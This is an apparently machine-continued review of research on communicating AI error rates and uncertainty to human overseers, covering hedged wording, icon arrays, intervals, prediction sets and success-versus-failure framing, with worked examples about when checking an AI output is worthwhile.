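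First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Both changes were statistically significant, while the effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and not significant. Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as a case in which hedging did not improve accuracy, but the published figures show that first-person hedges did.

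Because the questions had only two possible answers, anyone who rejected a wrong AI answer gave the right one. We can therefore calculate *d′*, the measure of discrimination, from the average results.

| What participants saw | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 47.8% | 9.8% | 1.24 |
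| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 40.1% | 11.3% | 0.96 |

People who saw first-person hedges appeared to judge answers better, rejecting more of the wrong ones without rejecting more of the right ones. But the researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

A hedge made participants in the first-person group more likely to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They rejected 52.0% of wrong answers with a hedge and 43.6% of those without one, and they also rejected slightly more of the right answers when these had a hedge. They were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were hedged (*d′* was about 1.3 in both cases). Participants in the impersonal group were worse at this when the answers were hedged, with a *d′* of 0.9 compared with 1.2 for unhedged answers.

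If the improvement over the group without hedges is more than chance, it must have another cause. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer. People in the first-person group were more likely to say that they had used the linked sources or searched the internet, but these differences were not significant. The analysis that separated right from wrong answers was exploratory and covered only eight questions, so the values of *d′* are rough.

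Participants' comments suggest why first-person hedges worked better. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. Readers can take "It's not clear" as a remark about medicine, which gives them less reason to doubt the system. However, first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

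Neither kind of hedge made the AI worth consulting in this experiment. The group without AI answered 74.2% of questions correctly, slightly more than the group with first-person hedges. But the AI was wrong half the time, and people using a more reliable one would probably do better than those without AI.

In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did not help people spot errors. These hedges were poorly targeted, since 69% of the placements that received one (29 of 42) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements. Hedging reduced acceptance of the 29 wrong placements from 57% to 41% and of the 13 correct ones from 87% to 49%, so the false warnings seem to have had more influence than the true ones.

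This result is compatible with the improvement that Steyvers and colleagues found. Their models' confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and wording based on those scores gave readers some of that information. In the puzzle study, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right placements from wrong ones, so the hedges could not help readers tell which placements were right.

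Better wording cannot help when a model is confidently wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues added similar-looking pieces to the puzzle, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty hardly changed. The models often moved their confidence from the right piece to a single lookalike instead of spreading it across several. They also rarely expressed doubt unprompted. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification after 6.2% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%, and vague hedges appeared less than 1% of the time.

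None of these three experiments compared people who saw a model's confidence in words with people who saw it as a number. Two studies from 2026 come close, but Markus and colleagues compared decimals with traffic lights, and Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with written explanations. A direct test would convert each confidence score into a phrase by a fixed rule, show different groups the phrase, the number or both, and count how many right and how many wrong answers from the model each group rejected.

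The phrase alone will probably do worse, because when a vocabulary has few words, the same word can cover risks that call for different decisions. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 had a 1% risk of error and 40 had a 16% risk. On the climate scale, both risks can be called "unlikely". An overseer who saw only that word, and read it as 18%, would check all 100 answers and lose 30 minutes more, on average, than one who saw the two numbers.

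## Do charts, icons and ranges help?

A picture can show the exact risk that a word like "unlikely" leaves vague. It can also show how uncertain an estimate is. Medical researchers have mostly tested pictures of a single risk, while AI researchers have mostly tested displays of uncertainty. Only some of the AI studies measured whether people's decisions improved.

### Pictures of a single risk

A full icon array shows every case and colours the affected ones. Ancker and colleagues found that people tend to see a risk as smaller when it is shown in a full array than when it is given as a percentage or a rate per 100. In seven of twelve findings the array lowered perceived probability or worry, and in the other five it made no difference. The array has this effect only when it replaces the number. In nine of ten findings, adding an array to a rate such as "7 in 100" changed neither how large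 the risk seemed nor how much it worried people.

Some designers draw only the affected cases:

```
■■■■■■■
```

People see a risk as larger when an icon array leaves out the pale squares that show unaffected cases. Five highly credible findings show this effect when partial arrays are compared with full ones, and three of four findings show it when they are compared with rates per 100. However, partial arrays did not worry people more than the numbers did. A bar chart whose axis stops at 10% probably has a similar effect, because the bar for a 7% risk fills most of the space.

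Other design choices seem to matter less. People judged risks to be the same size whether the icons were human figures or plain blocks. Scattering the coloured icons instead of grouping them had an effect in only one of eight findings. Two findings suggest that a risk seems larger in a bar chart than in an icon array, but comparisons of bar charts with numbers gave conflicting results.

An icon array may be most useful next to a 1-in-X figure, which tends to make risks seem larger than a rate per 100 does. In a highly credible experiment, adding an array narrowed this gap. A developer who has to print "about 1 in 14" could therefore add an array to reduce the exaggeration.

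These effects could change whether an overseer decides to check an output. Replacing "7%" with a full grid might slightly reduce the number of checks, and replacing it with seven coloured squares might increase it. The experiments don't show whether overseers would make better choices about which outputs to check.

### Denominator neglect

The usual explanation for these effects is denominator neglect, focusing on the number of affected cases and giving too little weight to the total. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* (Walker, Stange and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic demonstration. People try to draw a red jelly bean from one of two bowls. The large bowl has 7 red beans among 100, and the small one has 1 among 10. The small bowl offers the better chance, 10% against 7%, but people often choose the large one, some even though they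 know the small one is better.

Walker's team found a similar mistake with lottery scratch cards. They showed 193 people three cards, each with the number of prizes still unclaimed and the percentage of players' money that the card pays back. The card with the most prizes left had the worst payback, about 68%. People still gave it the highest rating for their chance of winning, 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.04 for the card with the fewest prizes and the best payback. The count influenced them even though they were shown the right percentage. A monitoring page that puts "30 errors found" beside "error rate: 0.3%" could mislead overseers in the same way. In a second experiment, showing the percentage as a graph improved people's judgements.

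Denominator neglect fits the results for partial pictures, which don't show the unaffected cases. It fits two other results less well. Ancker and colleagues describe a highly credible experiment in which making a partial array's printed denominator bold and red did not change how large the risk seemed. Adding a full array to "7 in 100" also makes the unaffected cases more visible, yet it rarely changes anything. Perhaps people who are given a number judge the size of the risk from it and pay little attention to the picture.

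### Easier to read, but the same advice

Pictures can help people notice differences between risks. Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018), in *Too Worried to Judge*, gave 143 psychology students statistics about breast cancer and high blood pressure. Half saw icon arrays, and the others read the same natural frequencies in text. All the students rated two chances from 1 to 8: that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, and that a woman with a high-salt diet has high blood pressure. Based on the counts they received, these chances were 20% and 33%.

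| | Chance according to the counts | Average rating, icons | Average rating, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 20% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| High blood pressure | 33% | 5.2 | 4.9 |

Students who saw icons rated the second probability clearly higher than the first. Among those who read the text, the difference was smaller and not quite statistically significant. The icon group also found the information easier to understand.

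Yet the format had no significant effect on how strongly students recommended a mammogram or a low-salt diet to a friend. For breast cancer, how severe they thought the disease was and how much the information worried them best predicted their recommendations. Their estimates of the probability helped predict their advice only for high blood pressure. If overseers are similar, presenting the risk more clearly may have little influence on their decisions about failures they already dread, such as the loss of a customer database.

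Among students who saw the breast cancer figures as icons, those with weaker number skills were more worried than those with stronger skills (5.8 compared with 4.8). Students who read the text showed no such gap.

In the wider medical evidence, Ancker and colleagues found no consistent differences in how icon arrays, bar charts and other graphics affect people's intentions. They grade this evidence as moderate. Four findings comparing pictures with numbers showed no difference in intentions or behaviour. In two others, pictures had more influence, once on condom use and once on willingness to have surgery.

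Animated and interactive graphics have not helped much either. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) reviewed 24 studies of such graphics, including a spinner that people could turn to see what might happen to them, grids on which they clicked to find the affected cases, and icons that moved to show that chance is random. The review found no strong evidence that these designs improved understanding, perceived risk or behaviour compared with static pictures.

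In one study, people performed worse with animated icon arrays than with static ones, and they preferred the static ones. In another, people who drew their own graph were worse at choosing the best treatment. Several experiments reported benefits from animation, but they compared it with numbers alone, so a still picture might have worked as well.

### Showing how uncertain the estimate is

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty that a single figure such as "7%" leaves out, by giving the range in which the true error rate plausibly lies. If a developer finds 7 errors in 100 answers, that range is about 3% to 14%, and it narrows as the developer checks more answers.

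For a single decision, the width of the range often doesn't matter. Suppose the error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The expected loss from accepting an output is the same as if the rate were known to be 3%, so an overseer with a 2% threshold should check either way. The range becomes useful when the overseer can gather more information before deciding. Someone with 10,000 such outputs to approve might test a sample first. If the true rate were 1%, accepting everything would lose about 5,000 minutes to errors, while checking everything would take 10,000.

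AI systems also predict quantities, such as how long a job will take. A prediction interval gives the range in which the outcome should fall at a stated rate, for example "between 25 and 70 minutes, 90% of the time". A distribution gives more detail by showing how likely each part of the range is. One way to draw it is a dot plot, in which each dot below stands for a 5% chance:

```
20–29 minutes  ●●
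30–39 minutes  ●●●●●
40–49 minutes  ●●●●●●
50–59 minutes  ●●●●
60–69 minutes  ●●
70–79 minutes  ●
```

An overseer who has to bring a website back online within an hour can count three dots at 60 minutes or more and work out that the chance of running late is 15%. The interval alone would not give that figure.

The medical evidence on ranges is mixed. Ancker and colleagues reviewed twelve comparisons of a single estimate with a range or a distribution. Showing the uncertainty made the risk seem larger or more worrying in five, and the others showed no difference. The reviewers draw no conclusion, partly because the results for perceived risk and worry differed within the same experiment.

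This verdict is stricter than their verdict on full icon arrays and numbers, where they graded the evidence "strong" with seven positive findings and five null ones. Under their rules, evidence conflicts when significant effects point in opposite directions, but none of these findings showed a range making a risk seem smaller. Ranges may therefore sometimes raise perceived risk a little. In another experiment, a wide interval raised perceived risk but a narrow one did not, which could mean that readers focus on the worse end.

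Three findings showed no effect from explaining the uncertainty in words, for instance by saying that nobody can predict one person's future. The reviewers found only one comparison that measured intentions, and it showed no difference. They could not tell whether showing uncertainty affects trust.

### Do people decide better when they see an AI's uncertainty?

Two sets of experiments measured accuracy, and both found a small improvement. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments whose methods and predictions were registered in advance. In the first, 445 people read descriptions of individuals and chose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail. One group had no AI help, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Each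 person made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

The AI's prediction accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. Showing its uncertainty as well raised accuracy by about another quarter of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People who saw the uncertainty were also better at knowing when they were right, and they took no longer to decide.

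In the second experiment, 600 people saw the AI's uncertainty as either a needle or a dot plot, which showed either a single probability or a distribution. The researchers had expected distributions to work better, especially as dot plots, but found no significant differences. The experiment was large enough to make a difference of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation unlikely. Knowing the AI's uncertainty seems to have helped slightly, but how it was drawn made little or no difference. Cao and colleagues did find a difference between formats in their skin cancer experiment, but it had only about a dozen people in each group.

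Even with the helpful display, nearly everyone would have been at least as accurate if they had accepted every AI prediction. In the first experiment, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only the prediction. Participants had the same facts as the AI, so they had little basis for correcting it.

*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested 201 people on pictures of plants and animals. Participants chose one of six labels for each of 32 pictures, then answered again after seeing the AI's ranking of the labels. About half also saw a probability for each label, shown as a percentage and a coloured bar that ranged from green (above 75%) to red (25% or less).

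| Correct final answers | Animals | Plants | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked labels only | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| Ranked labels with percentages and bars | 63% | 53% | 57% |
| The AI's first choice | 62% | 58% | 59% |

The percentages and bars raised accuracy by about five points without significantly raising confidence, so people became less overconfident on average. But they would still have gotten slightly more answers right by always accepting the AI's first choice.

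The quality of the AI's estimates limited the benefit. The system was an early image classifier, much weaker than current models. On 14 of the 32 pictures, it gave the right label a probability of 25% or less, so people who followed the colours would have avoided the right answer on those pictures. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the percentages from that of the bars, because participants saw both or neither.

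### When only reliance, trust or confidence changes

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how people respond to wider ranges. In the first of its two experiments, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an AI system's price range for each, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured reliance as how far people moved from their first estimate towards the middle of the AI's range, as a share of the full distance. Someone who started at $200,000, saw a range centred on $300,000 and settled on $250,000 would score 0.5.

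People relied less on the AI as its ranges became wider. They also changed their first estimate much less when it already lay inside the range, as if the AI had confirmed it. A wide range is more likely to include a poor first estimate, so it can reassure people who ought to reconsider.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether the source of the uncertainty matters. They told half the participants that the ranges reflected noise, because similar houses sell for different prices, and the other half that the AI had little data on houses like this one. The two groups did not differ significantly. Reliance seemed to fall somewhat faster in the second group, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

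In the second experiment, another 80 people saw either one overall range or the same range with separate ratings for noise and ignorance, each from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was similar, at 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings. Among people who saw the ratings, reliance dropped from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. Noise and ignorance again had similar effects.

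An overseer may need to respond differently when an AI is uncertain because it lacks knowledge than when the outcome itself is unpredictable. Asking an expert can reduce the risk of a mistake in the first case, but the expert may do no better than the AI in the second, so checking is less useful. People in these experiments could only decide how far to move towards the AI's estimate, so they had little reason to distinguish between the two.

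People were right to rely less on wide ranges in the first experiment, because the researchers had placed the middle of wider ranges further from the true price. But the researchers analysed how far people moved their estimates, not whether the final estimates were more accurate, so we can't say whether the ranges improved decisions.

*Trusting AI* (2025) has the same gap. It tested 147 people on nine scenes from video games. Participants chose a move after seeing an AI's prediction as a yes or no, then chose again after seeing its uncertainty. About a third changed their move in more than half of the scenes. The study did not measure whether the new moves were better, and the researchers had invented the AI's predictions. Everyone saw the uncertainty second, so some people may have changed their minds because they had another chance to think.

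According to the published figures, trust in AI rose for 48% of participants and fell for the other 52%. Some of the people counted as losing trust must have stayed the same, because the median change among participants with a favourable attitude to AI was zero, even though 57% of them were counted as losing trust.

The study also compared visual cues. People changed their move in 56% of cases when shades of green showed the uncertainty in football, in 24% when the thickness of arrows showed it in Pac-Man, and in 11% when the transparency of squares showed it in Minesweeper. Because each cue appeared in only one game, the differences could be due to the games as easily as to the cues.

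Professionals can find ranges hard to read too. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts, to use forecasts of patients' needs and staff absences. One version showed the forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, with a note that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

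Staff were good at identifying days when the schedule needed changing, scoring about 0.95 out of 1 with or without the band. They scored only 0.38 when asked which days had the most certain forecasts and 0.31 when asked which had the least certain. The band did not significantly change their scores on the questions both versions shared, but their confidence in their decisions dropped from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence would be useful if it made people look more closely at doubtful forecasts, but these participants often could not tell which forecasts were doubtful.

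A third version also compared past forecasts with what had happened. Staff then found more of the days when absence forecasts were most uncertain, and their average confidence was 4.44. The sample was small, and this version always came last, so practice may explain the improvement.

### Prediction sets

When an AI system has to choose among several possible answers, it can express uncertainty with a prediction set, which is a list of answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. The list is longer when the system is less certain.

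To build such lists, a developer takes past cases with known answers and records the probability that the model assigned to the right answer in each. If that probability was at least 8% in nine cases out of ten, the system lists every answer with a probability of 8% or more in a new case. Suppose a website goes down and the model assigns a probability of 55% to a database fault, 25% to a network fault, 14% to an expired certificate and 6% to a full disk. The overseer sees the first three causes. If the model assigns 95% to a database fault, the overseer sees only that cause.

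A list of fixed length is simpler, but it is the same length whether the AI is nearly certain or guessing. In the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, the AI originally supplied five labels for every picture, and the right one was among them for 27 of the 32 pictures (84%).

Trials of prediction sets have had mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared prediction sets with both fixed-length lists and the AI's single best guess. On easy pictures, people were no more accurate with prediction sets than with the other displays, and sometimes less accurate.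 Prediction sets had some advantage on pictures unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were short.

Both trials measured whether people chose the right answer, so they are better evidence about decisions than studies of trust are. The results are plausible because a longer list leaves more of the choice to the person. This helps people who can rule out the wrong candidates, but on an easy case it may only distract them from a good first guess.

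Overseers can also misread the stated rate, which is an average over all cases. Suppose a system that includes the right answer 90% of the time handles 1,000 cases. It gives a single answer in 700, of which 665 are right (95%), and a longer list in the other 300, of which 235 contain the right answer (78%). The system meets its 90% target overall, but there is a 22% chance that every answer on a longer list is wrong. A report would be more useful if it stated the rate separately for single answers and longer lists.

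## Does it matter whether a report speaks of success or of failure?

A report can truthfully say that a prediction set contains the right answer 90% of the time or that it misses the right answer 10% of the time. Describing the same result positively or negatively is called framing, and it can change what people plan to do. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this as strong, for both benefits and harms. People are more willing to choose a treatment after reading that 90% of patients survive than after reading that 10% die, and less willing to take a drug after reading that 10% of users get side effects than after reading that 90% do not.

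The evidence is more solid for harms than for benefits. All four findings on harms agree, while one of the three on benefits showed no effect on intentions. Only one finding concerns behaviour, and that behaviour was self-reported. Framing also changes how likely an outcome seems. In all eleven findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, people thought the outcome more likely when they read the chance that it would happen than the chance that it would not. For bad outcomes, the wording made a difference in four of eight findings.

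These findings come from laypeople, but professionals respond to framing too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which physicians chose surgery more often when they read survival rates than death rates. If overseers of AI react similarly, they will check fewer answers after reading "93% right" than after reading "7% wrong".

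### Why the wording might matter

One explanation is that people judge by the associations a word brings to mind, which are favourable for "right" and unfavourable for "wrong". Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people rated a treatment as more effective, and were more willing to recommend it, when it had a "50% success rate" than when it had a "50% failure rate". The two rates are equivalent, so the wording must have made the difference.

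Loss aversion is another explanation. People tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so a report about failures may prompt more caution than one about successes.

Readers may also treat the wording as a clue to what the author thinks. A developer who writes "7% of answers are wrong" could be hinting that 7% is high for such a system. A careful reader might reasonably take the hint, but would be misled if software had filled in a fixed template. Reporting both the success and failure rates, as in "93 in 100 answers are right and 7 are wrong", removes the hint.

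### Half as many failures, or 2 fewer in 1,000?

A report on a change can be worded accurately in even more ways. Suppose an update to an AI agent cuts serious failures from 4 to 2 in every 1,000 tasks.

| Wording | What the reader still has to find out |
|---|---|
| Half as many failures | How common failures were. A fall from 400 to 200 in 1,000 would also fit. |
| 0.2 percentage points fewer failures | How common failures were. A fall from 50% to 49.8% would also fit. |
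| 99.8% safe, up from 99.6% | Nothing, but the reader has to subtract from 100 to see that failures halved. |
| 2 in 1,000 instead of 4 in 1,000 | Nothing |

"Half as many" is a relative figure because it gives the new rate as a fraction of the old one. "0.2 percentage points fewer" is an absolute difference, and the last two rows give the absolute rates before and after.

An overseer needs the absolute failure rates to decide whether to keep checking. If the update cuts failures from 1 in 250 tasks to 1 in 500, and a one-minute check catches every fault, checking is worthwhile before the update when a failure would lose the overseer more than 250 minutes, and after it when the loss would be more than 500. The update should therefore change the decision only for overseers who would lose between 250 and 500 minutes. Someone who would lose 5,000 minutes should check every task before and after,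 but might stop on hearing that failures have halved.

Relative figures are more persuasive than absolute ones. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on how laypeople respond to differences between health risks. In 14 of 17 findings, a relative reduction had more effect on intentions than the rates before and after or the difference between them. Relative figures also made treatments seem more effective. The reviewers grade both results as strong, although the second rests on only two findings. In one of those, adding the relative reduction made the benefit seem larger even though people already had the rates before and after. Printing the absolute rates next to a relative figure such as "half as many" may therefore not cancel its effect.

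The least persuasive format seems to be the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a treatment for one of them to benefit. It affected intentions less than most other formats in six of seven findings. In this format, the update's benefit would be "one fewer serious failure in every 500 tasks".

Framing works differently for a change than for a single rate. Benda and colleagues found that people prefer a treatment described as cutting the chance of death from 10% to 5% over one described as raising the chance of survival from 90% to 95%. Two of three findings showed this preference, and the third came from a small sample. This may be because the same change is a larger proportion of the smaller number. An update that halves an AI system's failures, for example, might raise the number of tasks it completes safely by only 0.2%. A developer who wanted a system to look as good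 as possible would therefore report successes for a single version and the fall in failures for an update.

In two findings, people also worried less about a side effect when they read a starting risk plus an increase, such as "10 in 100, and 3 more", than when they compared the two total risks, 10 in 100 and 13 in 100.

Absolute rates are better for calculation. A reader of "2 in 1,000 instead of 4 in 1,000" can work out that 10,000 tasks will lead to about 20 serious failures instead of 40, but "half as many" alone doesn't give enough information to do this. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that people calculate with differences more easily when they see rates per 100 or per 1,000 than when they see percentages or 1-in-X figures. But in one large experiment, people answered questions about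 differences more accurately with percentages, so the advantage may be limited to arithmetic.

### A trial with dentists

Even professionals often misread absolute figures. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, gave 101 Brazilian dentists an invented scenario about gum disease in which 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth without treatment, 3 with treatment, and 2 with treatment plus antibiotics. Half the dentists read these counts. The others read that the starting risk was 4% and that the two treatments reduced it by 25% and 50%. Both groups then estimated how many patients in 100 each treatment would save from losing teeth; the right answers were 1 and 2.

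| | Absolute numbers | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Right about treatment alone | 33% | 25% |
| Right about treatment with antibiotics | 50% | 29% |
| Right about both | 31% | 25% |
| Answered 20 patients or more | 45% | 69% |
| Willingness to recommend antibiotics (1 to 10) | 6.1 | 7.0 |

Absolute numbers led to fewer gross overestimates and more correct answers about antibiotics. The differences in how many participants got both answers right and how many recommended antibiotics could easily be due to chance. The researchers planned the trial to detect a large gap in understanding (12% versus 35%), so it could have missed a moderate one.

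Many dentists who saw relative reductions wrongly answered 25 and 50, as if the percentages applied to all patients instead of the 4 in 100 at risk. Many who saw absolute numbers answered 97 and 98, crediting the treatments with every patient who kept their teeth, although 96 would have kept them anyway. This second mistake may explain why dentists who saw absolute numbers rated both treatments as more effective than the other group did, which is the reverse of the usual result.

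Someone who reads that an updated agent "completes 998 of 1,000 tasks without a serious failure" could credit the update with all 998, even though the old version completed 996. A report can prevent this mistake by stating the difference: "Of every 1,000 tasks, 4 used to fail seriously. The update prevents 2 of those failures."

### Incidents, comparisons and order

Developers often describe an incident next to a failure rate. For instance, a report might give a rate of "2 in 1,000" and add that the agent once deleted a customer's backups. Such stories make failures seem more likely. In three of the four findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, anecdotes about a bad outcome made that outcome seem more probable. The evidence on people's intentions is more mixed, with two findings showing a strong effect and two showing none. One of the latter two concerned recreational drugs, on which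 people may already have had firm views.

Anecdotes can also lead people to worse choices. Benda and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw only numbers tended to choose the treatment with the highest chance of success. Fewer people chose it when the researchers added stories about patients. An overseer faces a similar danger when two systems have different failure rates and the report describes a memorable incident from only one of them.

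Still, an incident can contain information that a rate lacks. If it shows that a failure does far more harm than the overseer had assumed, the overseer is right to lower the threshold for checking. But it is weak evidence of how often failures happen, because authors pick incidents that are interesting.

Adding an average risk for comparison seems to have less influence. For example, a report might give a 7% risk of error for one answer alongside the system's average of 3%. In three medical findings, adding the population average to a person's own risk did not change their intentions. Its effect on how large the risk seemed was inconsistent, appearing in 7 of 15 findings. Comparisons with unrelated dangers, such as car accidents, did not change perceived risk.

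Telling people what others chose has a stronger effect. In two highly credible experiments, patients were more likely to choose an option after reading that most people like them had chosen it. Putting "Most developers approve this command" in a permission prompt would be risky, because users already approve nearly all such prompts and the sentence doesn't indicate whether the command is safe.

The American Marketing Association's *Think twice before marketing AI as better than humans* describes four experiments in which "better than human" claims made consumers see AI as more of a threat to humanity. The experiments measured attitudes, so they don't show whether such claims affect how readily people accept an AI's advice.

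The order of information in a report may matter a little. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that people worry more about side effects when they read about the benefits first. In one experiment, this difference disappeared when people also saw the chances of other events for comparison.

### Framing an AI's accuracy

Few experiments have tested whether people's acceptance of an AI's advice depends on whether its accuracy is given as a success rate or an error rate, and their results conflict. Vicente and Matute summarize two earlier ones that compared "80% correct" with "20% wrong". Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected how people used an automated aid for spotting letters. Kim and Song found no difference between the wordings in a task about surviving in a desert, but either figure made people less willing to accept the AI's recommendations than no figure at all.

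Vicente and Matute then tested the same wordings on 175 students, who sorted images of tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI labelled 60 samples, 10 of them incorrectly. Those 10 had 40% dark and 60% light cells, but the AI labelled them as if most cells were dark. We can estimate discrimination by comparing students' responses to these samples with their responses to samples with 60% dark cells, for which the same label was right.

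| What students read about the AI | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 71% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 80% correct | 80% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 20% wrong | 87% | 7% | 2.6 |

Students who read "20% wrong" rejected more of the AI's mistakes than students who saw no figure, but almost no more of its correct labels. They seem to have become better at telling the two apart, probably because they looked at the samples more carefully. The two groups differed significantly only on the second half of the AI's mistakes, as the students without a figure came to follow the AI more often.

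Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but their data do not establish this, because the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The 7-point gap in how many of the AI's mistakes students rejected has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the wording could have a useful effect or none. Students who read "80% correct" later estimated a higher error rate for the AI (35%) than those who read "20% wrong" (27%), though some may have entered the AI's accuracy by mistake.

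A driving experiment also found no effect. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, had 30 people ride in a simulated self-driving car that advised them whether to brake at a crossing. Before each ride, they read about the car's chance of success or its chance of failure, in words such as "relatively high" and "relatively low". The wording changed neither their trust nor how often they followed the advice. But people had little need for the advice, and so little reason to care how the report described it, because they could usually see whether a pedestrian was there. They made the right choice 98% of the time and followed the advice about as often as it was right (in 76% of rides when it was right in 75%, and in 52% when it was right in half).

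A strong warning can improve people's decisions even when a change of emphasis does not. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes experiments in which people without medical experience were trained to find cancers in mammograms, using software that drew a red box around suspicious areas. In the first experiment, 40 participants read either that the software could help them find cancers or that it could make them miss some. Which message they read had no effect. In the second, the researchers strengthened the messages and explicitly told people to use the software or to ignore it. Those who received the warning raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, and they still benefited when it was right. This improvement in discrimination came from a warning combined with an instruction,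 not from restating a number. When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers.

The wording also matters when a language model reads the report, as may happen when a company replaces human approval with an automatic check. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models the same probabilities framed as gains and as losses. In 32% of 6,644 cases, the recommendation changed between "yes", "uncertain" and "no". Over 90% of these changes were one step towards "no" under the loss framing, which also led all seven models to rate the risk as higher on average. The loss framing seems to shift the threshold for acceptance. A company that uses a model as a reviewer could give it each report in both wordings and send the case to a person whenever the two recommendations differ.

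## Should a report rate the whole system, one answer or one part of an answer?

A figure such as "93% right" can describe everything an AI system does, its work on one kind of task, a single answer, or one claim within that answer. A narrower figure fits the overseer's decision more closely, but it is harder to estimate well.

### Levels of an estimate

| Level | Example | What it helps the overseer decide |
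|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 90% of this system's answers are right. | Whether to use the system at all |
| Similar cases | 50% of its database changes are right. | Which tasks to give it |
| One answer | This answer is 70% likely to be right. | Whether to check this answer |
| One claim | The second step is 60% likely to be right. | Where to start checking |
| One word | The model gave this word a probability of 40%. | Which words to look at again |

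A system's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a coding assistant writes 1,000 changes, of which 900 edit web pages and 100 alter a database. It gets 850 of the web page changes right (94%), but only 50 of the database changes (50%). Its overall accuracy is 90%.

Suppose also that a check takes one minute and a missed fault wastes five, so checking is worthwhile when the risk is above 20%. An overseer who knows only the overall risk of 10% accepts everything and loses 500 minutes. An overseer who knows the separate rates for page edits and database changes accepts the edits, checks the changes and loses 350 minutes.

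Dividing the record further soon leaves too few cases for a precise estimate. If the system got 50 of 100 database changes right, its true success rate could plausibly be between 40% and 60%. If only ten of those changes renamed a column, and five of the ten were right, the plausible range for column renames is 24% to 76%.

Ratings of single claims are hard to combine into a rating of the whole answer. If an answer makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 95%. An overseer who sees ten high ratings can't tell from them which case applies.

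### Overall accuracy and similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance in an experiment with 272 participants. It reports that stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but stating its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. An earlier paper, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, and its figures support only part of this account.

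Participants judged whether each of 40 people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and working hours. They had ten practice cases first, and they learned after every decision whether it was right. One group had no AI, while the other four saw the prediction of a simple statistical model that was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

The last three columns below compare the odds of following the AI with the odds in the group that saw only its answer. Odds are the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it. "Doubtful mistakes" are wrong predictions with a confidence score or similar-case accuracy below 80%, and "confident mistakes" are wrong predictions with a higher score or accuracy.

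| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Right predictions | Doubtful mistakes | Confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
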